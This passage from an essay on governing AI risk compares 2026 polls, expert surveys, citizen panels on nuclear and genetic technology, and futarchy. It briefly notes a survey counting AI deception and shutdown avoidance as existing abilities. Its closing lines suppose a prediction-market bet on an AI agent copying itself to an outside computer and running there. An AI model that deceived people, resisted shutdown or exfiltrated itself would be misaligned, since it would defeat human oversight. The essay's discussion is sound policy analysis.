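Support for a halt is 30, 48 or almost 65 percent across the three polls. Opinion may have changed between them, but the wording alone could explain the differences. In the Quinnipiac poll, a person who wants AI to develop more slowly can choose that answer. In the Politico poll, the same person has to choose between a pause and carrying on, and in the Bryson Gillette poll they can support a pause and slow development together.

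In a real referendum, the choice of options on the ballot could decide the result. Voters would probably choose pausing over continuing if they answered as they did for Politico. If the options were stopping and slowing down, slowing down would probably win, because only 30 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents preferred to stop, and those who wanted neither would presumably choose the milder measure. Slowing down is the position most likely to win against any single alternative, so the CBS summary is a fair description of public opinion.

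The Future of Life Institute's involvement is a reason to check the questionnaire. Before answering, respondents read that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits. These descriptions could have made people more cautious, but the result is consistent with other polls. The share favoring slow, regulated development, nearly three-quarters, is close to the 77 percent who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop or slow down.

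Responses are more positive when the question is about AI in general. Barrab (2026), in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reports that 56 percent of 2,011 registered voters interviewed by HarrisX in July 2026 had a favourable view of AI and 36 percent an unfavourable one. This doesn't contradict the other polls, since people can view AI favourably and still want limits on it.

### Jobs, distrust and loss of control

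Whether these majorities are evidence about catastrophe depends on why people want to slow AI down. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry is self-driving trucks taking his job. He also mentions the film *Terminator* and says he doesn't know where it will all end.

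The driver's two worries bear on different questions. If he wants AI to slow down because of his job, his answer contains no information about how likely a catastrophe is, though his job may still be a good reason to vote for a slowdown. The jury theorems apply only when votes express beliefs about one shared question, and "too fast" mixes beliefs and wishes about unemployment, power, fraud and extinction. A 64 percent majority on the pace of AI therefore does not show that most people think catastrophe is likely.

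Distrust is probably a large part of it. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. This distrust predates the events of September. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31 to 27 percent in a year. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026.

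Distrust can be a sensible reason for caution even in someone who knows nothing about how AI models work. But it is a more direct reason for outside inspection than for a slower pace, and most people also say they want inspection. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development.

In the same poll, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so.

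### What researchers say

AI experts are much more hopeful about the technology than the public is. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 with a survey of 1,013 experts between August and October that year.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
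| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Expect fewer jobs overall within 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Not confident that the government will regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

Although the experts were hopeful about AI, 56 percent of them worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating it than that it would go too far. The public's figure was almost the same, at about six in ten. An epistocracy of these experts might therefore have regulated AI much as the public wanted, though for different reasons.

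The experts weren't more optimistic about everything. Sixty-two percent of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public, so most of them agreed with the Minnesotan about his own trade.

A larger survey found similar results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. Eighty-seven percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, the figures were 57 and 28 percent. Some of the gap reflects uncertainty, since 15 percent of the British public gave neither answer, compared with 4 percent of the researchers. Excluding those people narrows the gap in the first figure from 30 percentage points to about 24.

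O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent, which fits the American public's greater fear of human misuse. Only 3 percent named existential risk, which O'Donovan and colleagues take as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate.

The 3 percent figure counts only researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry, so it doesn't show how many think the danger deserves precautions. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, because it is happening now. The figure also depends on how one sorts the answers. Separate categories cover alignment and control (4.0 percent), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Together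 with existential risk, these come to at most 12 percent, since one answer could fall into several categories. That is still a small minority, but it is as large as any single worry on the list.

A German study found the same difference in outlook outside the United States and Britain. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, describes how Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic experts to rate scenarios for the next ten years. In judging a scenario's overall value, the experts gave its benefits about three times as much weight as its risks. The public gave risks far more weight than the experts did. The experts also thought a total loss of human control very unlikely. The two groups therefore differed in values as well as beliefs. The researchers collected the data in early 2023,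 when the most capable AI models were far weaker than they are now.

### The missing question about pace

None of these expert surveys asked whether AI was developing too fast. O'Donovan and colleagues came closest, by asking whether researchers agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. A person could disagree with that statement without wanting a slowdown, because they could be content with the present speed. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks, was inevitable were much more likely to agree with the statement. They were also more likely than researchers who doubted it was inevitable to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5 percent compared with 1 percent). So expecting very powerful AI seems to lead some researchers to favour rapid development and a few to worry most about existential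 risk or alignment.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a smaller survey in which 77 percent of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence. A company could share that priority without slowing down.

The Bryson Gillette survey from autumn 2025 asked about approaches to AI development. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in any other group. But these workers supported heavily regulated development most, so at least 52 percent must have supported that too, and some must have supported both. People often agree with whatever a pollster reads out, and a general sample of 2,000 adults probably included few AI workers, so the survey is weak evidence of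 what AI workers want.

The same survey tested people on what AI can already do. Seventy-nine percent of high scorers considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. But 46 percent of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert favoured unrestricted development, an unusually high share. An epistocracy that selected voters by exam would therefore have a more cautious electorate than one that selected them by self-declared expertise or occupation.

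However, the survey's test gave points for answering that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Those answers are defensible, but people who already feared AI were more likely to give them, so part of the link between knowledge and worry comes from the test itself.

### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has a list of all AI experts, so each research team makes its own. Pew's researchers wrote to authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some of which covered policy and ethics. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server, including scientists from other fields who used AI as a tool. Pew's experts could therefore include an ethicist, and O'Donovan's a biologist. Both lists would probably leave out an engineer who tests unreleased models and never publishes.

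The make-up of the sample can change the result of an expert survey. In the Pew survey, 63 percent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 percent of female experts. The overall figure of 56 percent implies that only about a quarter of the experts were women. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been just under 50 percent. Views also differed by employer. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent at private companies. These differences illustrate Estlund's worry about hidden biases among the qualified, though the survey can't show which group is biased.

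Most people who receive such surveys don't answer them. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers, of whom 7.6 percent started the questionnaire, and analysed answers from 4.3 percent. In that group, 87 percent saw AI's benefits as at least matching its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public. If researchers with this view were twice as likely to take part as the rest, the true share would be 77 percent. They would have to be about five times as likely to take part for the true share to fall to 57 percent. The low response rate therefore makes the exact figure doubtful, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between researchers and the public.

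Timing is a bigger problem in comparing the experts with the public of September 2026. The experts in the Pew and O'Donovan surveys answered in 2024, before two years of rapid progress, and may have become more worried or more confident since then. Comparing their answers with the latest polls therefore can't establish that the public is more alarmed than the experts, because any gap could be due to the years between the surveys.

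### The news of September 2026

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the week before the September polls. A researcher left Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay urging the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

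These calls carry some weight because the leaders seem to be arguing against their own commercial interests, though a company can gain from a slowdown that also binds its rivals. About half the respondents in the Politico poll thought that leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Sincere leaders can still be wrong, and one essay and two endorsements of it are weaker evidence of the danger than three independent studies would be.

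Most of the public's caution predates the news. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports an early 2026 Fox News poll in which six in ten voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63 percent for February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71 percent in a May Economist/YouGov poll. AP-NORC's 64 percent in late September is within the range of these earlier results. Small shifts are hard to detect across polls with different wording. Pew recorded 16 percent as "not sure", and without them its February figure would be 75 percent. The fear of extinction may have grown more than the general unease about pace, but showing that would take an earlier poll with the same question.

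Opinions that stay the same aren't necessarily independent, because people can share an old mistake. The truck driver's *Terminator*, for example, came out in 1984. Where opinion did change with the news, the change adds little evidence about the danger. If Amodei's essay raised support for a slowdown by ten points, that would show the essay was persuasive, but it would be further evidence of danger only if readers could tell sound arguments about future AI from unsound ones.

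Party loyalty explains some opinions about AI better than others. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Democrats who had confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent between late 2024 and August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. Overall confidence stayed at 46 percent. The two parties can hardly have learned opposite facts about AI, so most of that change probably came from politics. But 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans still wanted strict regulation. 54 percent of Republicans also told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, although their president opposed slowing it down, so many of them were not simply copying his view on pace.

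### What a majority can settle

AP-NORC's margin of error of 2.9 percentage points describes how far the sample's answers are likely to be from those of all American adults, not how far American adults are from the truth. Interviewing everyone in the country would eliminate sampling error but would not correct any mistake the public shares. So neither a poll of the public nor a survey of experts can show that AI really is developing too fast.

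Most polls are also weak evidence of how much risk people will accept, because they omit what people would have to give up to reduce it. When 86 percent of respondents support safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", they could be willing to wait six weeks or ten years. A more useful survey would ask experts and the public about the same trade-off in the same month, such as a two-year delay in new medicines in return for cutting the chance of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, and would vary the figures at random. If the two groups still disagreed when given the same probabilities, the cause would more likely be their values than their forecasts.

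The public may also be willing to leave much of the decision to others. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth. An epistocrat could welcome that answer, but it is also a democratic mandate to delegate, which voters could later withdraw.

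## Citizens who have ruled on hazardous technologies

People who answer a poll about AI have no power over it, but a few times ordinary citizens have decided what happened to a dangerous technology, or advised a decision-maker who listened. Three well-known cases concern genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a finished nuclear plant in Austria, and two partly built reactors in South Korea.

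### The Cambridge board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, and some worried about accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much American medical research, issued safety guidelines that graded laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in crowded Cambridge, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council then voted 5 to 4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months.

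The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a City of Cambridge memo (1976). He picked residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. They weren't a random sample, and some had relevant training, though Cambridge Day notes that none had done biological research. Sullivan rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because they would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists and few of them still had an open mind.

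The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones, and the council soon made almost all its recommendations law. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains that the new ordinance banned P4 work and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. The universities' committees had to include laboratory technicians as well as scientists, according to the National Library of Medicine. The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them.

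The decision turned out well. The rules slowed some work, and the Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained that Cambridge forbade experiments the NIH allowed. But when the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge to the neighbouring towns because the battle there "has been fought". Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in Somerville, which had no rules, after residents objected. By 2024 about ninety communities around Boston had their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Harvard and MIT probably did more than the rules to attract these companies, but the rules clearly didn't drive the industry away.

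The board came to nearly the same conclusion as the NIH, so the case is good evidence that laypeople can follow a technical dispute. It is much weaker evidence that they judge danger better than experts do, because a board that approved every technology and added a few precautions would have done just as well here.

The Harvard geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, says the fear was both overblown and underblown, because almost everyone worried about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. This may be partly because Sullivan had asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health within the city, and told it to study containment and accidents such as fires. A citizens' board that is asked only whether an AI model might escape its developers' control could likewise overlook people who want to use it to make weapons.

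### The Austrian referendum

Austria's nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, was complete and had all its permits when the country voted on whether to switch it on. Nobody organised hearings for the voters, who learned about the plant from the parties, the press and an anti-nuclear movement that held demonstrations, wrote to newspapers and ran public discussions. The House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* describes how the opposition People's Party withdrew its support in 1977 while the governing Social Democrats continued to back the plant.

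On 5 November 1978, 1,606,308 people (50.47 percent) voted against the plant, according to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*. The margin was about 30,000 votes, so the plant would have opened if some 15,000 people had switched sides. Voters following two parties of similar size could produce a result this close, so we can infer very little from it about what they knew.

The anti-nuclear group PLAGE, in *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, recalls that the strongest argument for voting Yes was that the country couldn't waste all the money it had spent. Taken literally, this is a mistake, since the money was gone whichever way people voted. A sensible version of the argument is that once a plant is built, the only remaining costs are those of running it safely and dismantling it later, so a voter could reasonably oppose building a plant but favour using a finished one.

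Parliament banned nuclear power that December. The owners kept the plant ready to run until 1985, when they agreed to liquidate the company. Zwentendorf nuclear power plant's *After the Referendum* puts the total cost at about €1.02 billion, but most of that wasn't a cost of the referendum, because the plant was built before the vote.

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 then made the vote against the Zwentendorf nuclear plant look wise to most Austrians. But the disaster is weak evidence about Zwentendorf, because the two plants had different designs and management. Decades of safe operation would not have shown that a Yes vote was right either. With a one in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, the plant would have had a 99.7 percent chance of running for 30 years without one. If the annual risk had been ten times higher, the chance would still have been 97 percent, so 30 years without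 a severe accident would hardly have helped anyone determine which risk was the true one.

### The Shin-Kori panel

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to abandon nuclear power. Two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were then 28.8 percent complete and had cost about $1.4 billion. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) notes that almost 4 million people lived within 30 kilometres of the site, compared with 160,000 around the Fukushima plant. Moon suspended construction and promised to accept a citizen panel's advice.

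Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, describes the procedure in detail. A government-appointed committee surveyed 20,000 people and drew 500 at random from the 5,981 who were willing to take part, balancing the panel by age, sex and initial opinion. Of these, 471 stayed to the end. Over about a month they received:

- a 70-page booklet with a chapter by each side, printed in reverse order in half the copies;
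- eleven video lectures, and answers to their questions from experts on both sides;
- a three-day meeting with presentations, discussions in groups of nine or ten, and a chance for each group to question both sides.

Nuclear experts checked the booklet's numbers, but nobody checked its other arguments. Some participants complained that an hour was too short for ten people to discuss a topic, especially because they spent much of it agreeing on which question to ask.

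In the final survey, 59.5 percent of the panel wanted to finish the reactors. But 53.2 percent wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run, while 35.5 percent wanted to keep it at the existing level. Moon accepted both results. The panel had rated safety as the most important consideration, at 6.7 out of 7. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, suggests that they still voted to finish the reactors because they thought the country couldn't switch to other sources of energy quickly enough.

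Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019) report in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* that the number of undecided panel members fell from about 130 to about 13 during the three-day meeting, or from roughly 28 to 3 percent of the panel. Isozaki found that most of those who had started the process undecided chose to resume construction.

Opinion in the rest of the country barely changed. In Gallup Korea's polls, summarised in Aju Daily's *Public opinion split over proposed shutdown of two nuclear reactors*, 37 percent supported construction and 41 percent opposed it in July, compared with 40 and 41 percent in September. The panel's month of study therefore probably changed its members' minds. Some of the gap between the panel and the public could arise because only three in ten of those surveyed for the panel had volunteered to join it, though balancing the panel by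 initial opinion should have limited this effect.

A change of mind needn't be an improvement, and the format seems to have influenced people's opinions. *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes*, a statistical study of the panel, finds that small-group discussion changed people's choices the most, which fits the results of the Buenos Aires experiment. It also finds that televised debates moved people towards stopping construction, while expert debates moved them towards resuming it. An organiser could therefore have shifted the result by giving more time to one format, without misleading anyone. Reversing the panel's 19-point lead would have taken a large shift, but a small one would have been enough in a vote as close as Austria's.

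Japan's government had used the same method in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, to ask how much nuclear power the country should use in 2030. According to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*, support for using none rose from 32.6 percent to 41.1 percent after participants received background material, and to 46.7 percent after they met. So informed discussion doesn't always raise or always lower support for nuclear power. The two results are compatible, since the Japanese panel was setting a long-term goal and the Korean panel also wanted to use less in the long term. Nobody knows whether the Korean panel would have given the same answers if it had met a year after an accident at home.

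Korean opinion on the long-term question now looks very different. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey* reports that in January 2026, 82 percent of respondents considered nuclear power necessary and 61.9 percent wanted the government to go ahead with planned new plants. This doesn't prove the panel wrong, because its members answered a different question in different circumstances, and part of that question was how much risk to accept. An essay in the Korea JoongAng Daily, *Why deliberative polling?*, defends asking citizens such questions because technocrats deciding alone would have to rely on somebody's values, probably their own.

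### Expert control before Fukushima

Experts have also failed to control a hazard they understood. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, commissioned by Japan's parliament, the National Diet, and published in 2012, concluded that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. Regulators and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the plant could cause a total loss of power. The regulators, whose agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, didn't make TEPCO fix the problem.

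The people in charge therefore had the relevant knowledge but little incentive to act on it. Neither a voter exam nor replacing the regulators with better engineers who had the same employer would have helped. South Korea's nuclear industry had similar problems. The Diplomat describes how it covered up a loss of power at one plant and falsified safety documents for components, which helps explain why many Koreans no longer trusted experts to decide on their own about Shin-Kori.

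But the failure at Fukushima doesn't show that citizens would have done better. A panel that met in 2008 and heard only from TEPCO and its regulators would probably have been reassured. It might have done better if it had also heard from a seismologist who disagreed, but the organisers would have had to know that such a person was worth inviting. Japan was also a democracy, and its voters didn't insist on an independent regulator until after the accident.

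The commission shows one strength of democracies, because an elected parliament was able to expose the regulators' failure in public. It did so a year too late for Fukushima but in time to help other plants. A global catastrophe might not allow a second chance.

### What a handful of cases can show

Even if all three citizen decisions were right, they would be weak evidence that the procedure is reliable. A procedure that is right half the time would get all three right one time in eight, and one that is right only 37 percent of the time would do so about one time in twenty.

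It's also unclear what would count as a success. No epidemic came out of Cambridge's laboratories, but that could be because the precautions worked or because there was never much danger. To tell which, one would have to compare Cambridge with otherwise identical cities that allowed the same research without precautions, preferably hundreds of them, since a rare accident might not happen in any single city. Austria would likewise have to be compared with an Austria that opened its nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. If coal replaced the electricity the plant would have generated, the comparison should also count deaths from air pollution.

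These three cases are famous partly because they were dramatic or well organised, so they are a poor guide to how citizens usually decide. A town that approved a chemical plant after one routine hearing would seldom appear in the literature, whether or not the plant later had a serious accident.

The three procedures also had little in common. A city manager picked the Cambridge board, every Austrian adult could vote, and the Koreans were a random sample of volunteers. Both smaller bodies approved the technology, and the Austrian electorate rejected it. These results don't show that people become less fearful as they learn more, because the Japanese panel moved in the opposite direction.

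None of these groups decided about a danger to humanity as a whole, either. Cambridge came closest, because some people there feared an organism that would spread around the world. Harvard's biohazards chairman asked why people were talking only about Cambridge, since an escaped organism might go anywhere. But the city had power only over laboratories in Cambridge. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and one of Biogen's founders, avoided the delay by doing important cloning experiments in Britain. Developers could likewise avoid a national ban on training more capable AI models by training them in another country.

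### Asking citizens about AI

Citizens have also begun to deliberate about AI. In 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents to discuss the future of AI in Europe. Because the subject was very broad, their conclusions are better evidence of what people want from AI than of how they would judge the chance of a disaster.

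At other events, members of the public have tested AI models. At one in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, in February 2024, participants looked for faults and explored how Black Americans might use the models. Such work suits a varied group, but these events attract volunteers, who may not be varied. Finding faults in today's models also doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

To learn whether deliberation changes people's views of catastrophic risk, the organisers of a panel on AI would have to ask members about that risk directly, in the same words before and after. They should also ask separately about likelihood, acceptable risk and policy. If members of the Korean panel had answered only the question about the two reactors, for example, Moon would have heard a simple vote for nuclear power. Organisers could also run several panels at once and give each a different selection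 of experts. If the panels' final estimates followed the views of the experts they had heard, the estimates would reflect the organisers' choice of experts more than the danger.

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the buildings in which companies train and run AI models. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, by CNBC's count. Opponents mainly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Residents know a good deal about these things and are entitled to decide what they will put up with. But the votes were not judgments about the risk of catastrophe. They may slow AI down if enough places refuse data centres, though a company that loses one vote can often build in another county.

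### Assemblies by lot and lasting groups

Landemore would go well beyond occasional panels and give assemblies chosen by lot a central place in government. A random sample resembles the population more closely than a parliament does, and its members can study one subject for weeks, which few voters have time to do. They also don't have to win the next election, so they have less reason to put off costly precautions. She has suggested that AI could help run such assemblies on a large scale, so that much of the population would eventually serve in one.

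The Korean panel supports some of this. Ninety-four percent of the people selected completed the process, nearly everyone watched the lectures, and the members reached a more detailed position than either side had offered them. But they had no power of their own, since Moon chose the question and could have ignored the answer. Using AI to run an assembly about AI also creates a possible conflict of interest, because a company whose product summarised the discussion could gain or lose a lot of money depending on the result.

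The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think this approach misunderstands how democracy works. In their view, people mostly take part in politics as members of groups with interests to defend, such as parties, churches and unions, and work out what they want by acting together over many years. Democracy survives because losers who expect another chance to win keep bargaining instead of breaking the rules. A temporary assembly of strangers can't create that loyalty to the rules. Farrell and Han think citizens' juries can play a useful supporting role, but they note that President Macron's assemblies in France appear not to have reduced discontent.

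Doctors and scientists at first dominated the debate over the American algorithm for deciding which patients receive donated kidneys, but patients and donors' families forced their way into it. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. The example supports the claim that people with opposed interests can settle a technical question if they have to keep dealing with one another. It's a less encouraging model for AI, since ten years may be too long to wait, and the victims of a future catastrophe can't organise the way kidney patients can. AI companies are already organised, so a process that relies on negotiation between lasting groups might favour them.

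Farrell and Han mainly explain what keeps a democracy stable, while Landemore also asks what makes its decisions good. A country could need both political pressure and calm deliberation, and Cambridge had both. Its board would not have existed without a group of radical scientists, a combative mayor and neighbourhoods that already distrusted Harvard, though it is usually remembered as a triumph of deliberation. In Boston, Mission Hill residents who had spent years fighting a diesel power station used the same organisation to oppose a genetics laboratory, and helped win rules like those in Cambridge.

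Events after the Cambridge board disbanded also support Farrell and Han. The city committee that was supposed to enforce the rules lost so many members that by 1979 its chairman warned it would soon be unable to act. In 1978 the council had accidentally repealed the rules. According to Scheffler, this came to light in 1980, when Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory. The company wanted clear rules before it spent millions on a building, so it helped the city revive them.

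## Prediction markets and other ways to divide the work between voters and experts

In a referendum or a citizens' assembly, the same people say what they want and predict which policies will achieve it. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes separating these jobs. Under this system, called futarchy, voters and their representatives define national welfare and measure it afterwards, while people who bet in markets determine which policies the country adopts. Hanson argues that democracies often fail to pool what people know, while speculative markets do this very well.

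A law that required a licence to train advanced AI models would go through these steps:

1. Parliament adopts a welfare index from 0 to 100 that combines income, health and deaths.
2. An exchange opens two markets in a contract that pays one cent for every point on the index in 2036. Trades in one market count only if the licensing law passes, and trades in the other count only if it fails.
3. People trade for a few weeks. The contract ends up at 62 cents in the market with the law and 60 cents in the market without it.
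4. Because 62 is higher than 60, the law takes effect. The exchange cancels every trade in the other market and returns the money.
5. In 2036 officials measure the index. If it stands at 66, somebody who bought at 62 cents makes 4 cents on each contract.

Futarchy is hard to place between democracy and epistocracy. Everyone has an equal vote on the goals, and anyone may trade without passing an exam. But influence over policy depends on money. People who bet well gain more of it, so over time the system favours those with a record of being right. It also favours the rich, since a nurse who knows something important about a hospital's computers but has no savings can hardly move a price.

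### Betting on extinction

Prediction markets work badly on distant catastrophes, even if every trader is well informed. For example, a contract might pay one dollar at the end of 2040 if a catastrophe has happened by then. If the true probability is 1 percent and other investments earn 4 percent a year, the contract is worth less than 0.6 cents today.

Overpriced contracts are even harder to correct. Someone who bets against the catastrophe has a 99 percent chance of receiving a dollar in 2040. That chance is worth about 57 cents today, so they will bet only if the other side puts up at least 43 cents of the dollar. At any price between 0.6 and 43 cents, nobody who knows the true probability can profit by trading, so the price could stay wrong for years. An exchange could fix most of this by paying interest on the money it holds. But a licensing law that cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.7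 percent would still change the price by only 0.3 cents, and trading fees could easily exceed that.

Paying interest gives traders no reason to bet that a catastrophe will kill everyone, because they couldn't use their winnings. The price of such a contract should therefore be close to zero whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 30 percent. The problem is less severe for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because most traders would survive, although the exchange might not survive to pay them.

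Under futarchy, the result could be worse than a missing forecast, because the market prices could lead to the more dangerous policy. Suppose that without a licensing law, humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving with a welfare index of 70, and a 5 percent chance of dying out, which scores 0. With the law, the chance of survival rises to 99 percent but the index reaches only 68. The expected score is 66.5 without the law and 67.3 with it, so the law is better by the voters' own measure. But traders care only about futures in which they can spend their winnings, so they will price the contract at about 70 cents without the law and 68 with it, and the law will be rejected.

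A sceptic could instead lend a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist would repay it with interest in 2040 if humanity is still here. At 4 percent interest, a fair repayment is $173 if there is no danger, $175 if the chance of extinction is 1 percent, and $247 if it is 30 percent. Loans like this might show that somebody puts the chance of extinction at 30 percent, but not whether they put it at 1 percent or 0.1 percent, because the risk that the borrower won't pay affects the fair repayment far more than that difference does.

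### Prices that mislead about cause and effect

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that even a perfectly accurate conditional market estimates the wrong quantity. Its price shows how likely an outcome is if one *observes* that a policy has passed, whereas a government needs to know how likely the outcome is if it *makes* the policy pass.

Suppose a licensing law would halve the risk of catastrophe in all circumstances. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that advanced AI is dangerous, in which case the risk is 10 percent without the law and 5 percent with it. Otherwise the risk is 0.2 percent without the law and 0.1 percent with it. Parliament has an 80 percent chance of passing the law if AI is dangerous, because alarming incidents will come to light, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Accurate market prices would imply a 2.6 percent risk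 of catastrophe if the law passes and a 0.8 percent risk if it fails, so a reader of those prices would conclude that the law triples the danger.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives a similar example, in which a market puts the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States at one in three if Hillary Clinton wins an election. Whether Kim Jong-un is still in power in North Korea affects both the election result and the chance of an attack, so the price doesn't help voters decide whom to vote for.

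Hanson replies that the bias arises because decision-makers have information that traders lack. If officials and other insiders may trade, and everybody knows exactly when the decision will happen, prices at that moment should already reflect what the officials know, so passing the law would reveal nothing new. This would remove much of the bias in the example, provided the insiders did trade. Some bias would remain, because a trader who buys on Monday still doesn't know what others will learn before the decision on Friday.

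Randomisation is a more reliable fix. A government could open markets on a thousand proposals, pick one at random, decide it by tossing a coin, and cancel the bets on all the others. Since a coin toss can't depend on how dangerous AI is, the prices would reflect the effects of each policy. Traders could also use the same money in every market, because only one would count. But the government would have to abide by the coin toss, and few parliaments would agree to leave an AI licensing law to chance, even if it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being picked. They would object more strongly for more important laws.

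### Manipulation and thin markets

An AI company that opposed licensing could try to push the contract's price from 62 cents down to 59 in the market that assumes the law passes. If it succeeded, the law would fail, the exchange would cancel the trades in that market, and the company would get all its money back.

Hanson argues that when someone tries to bias a price, other traders have a reason to trade against them. Anyone who thinks the contract is worth 62 cents can buy it from the company at 59, and if enough people do, the law passes and they can expect to make money at the company's expense. In his analysis, a desire to bias the price has no effect if other traders know about it. If it is hidden, it makes the price less accurate but doesn't push it in a predictable direction.

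That is plausible for a busy market in next month's interest rates. In a market that won't pay out until 2036, the opposing traders would have to tie up a lot of money for ten years, and they would earn nothing if the company won. Hanson's remedy for thin trading is a subsidized automated trader that always quotes a price. People with information can then always find someone to trade with, but there may not be any people with information.

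### Bets on warnings and forecasts of forecasts

Traders who correctly bet on human extinction would not be alive to collect their winnings, but they could bet on events that would come before it. For instance, they could bet on whether an AI agent will copy itself to an outside computer and keep running there for a week before the end of 2028. These bets would also pay out soon.

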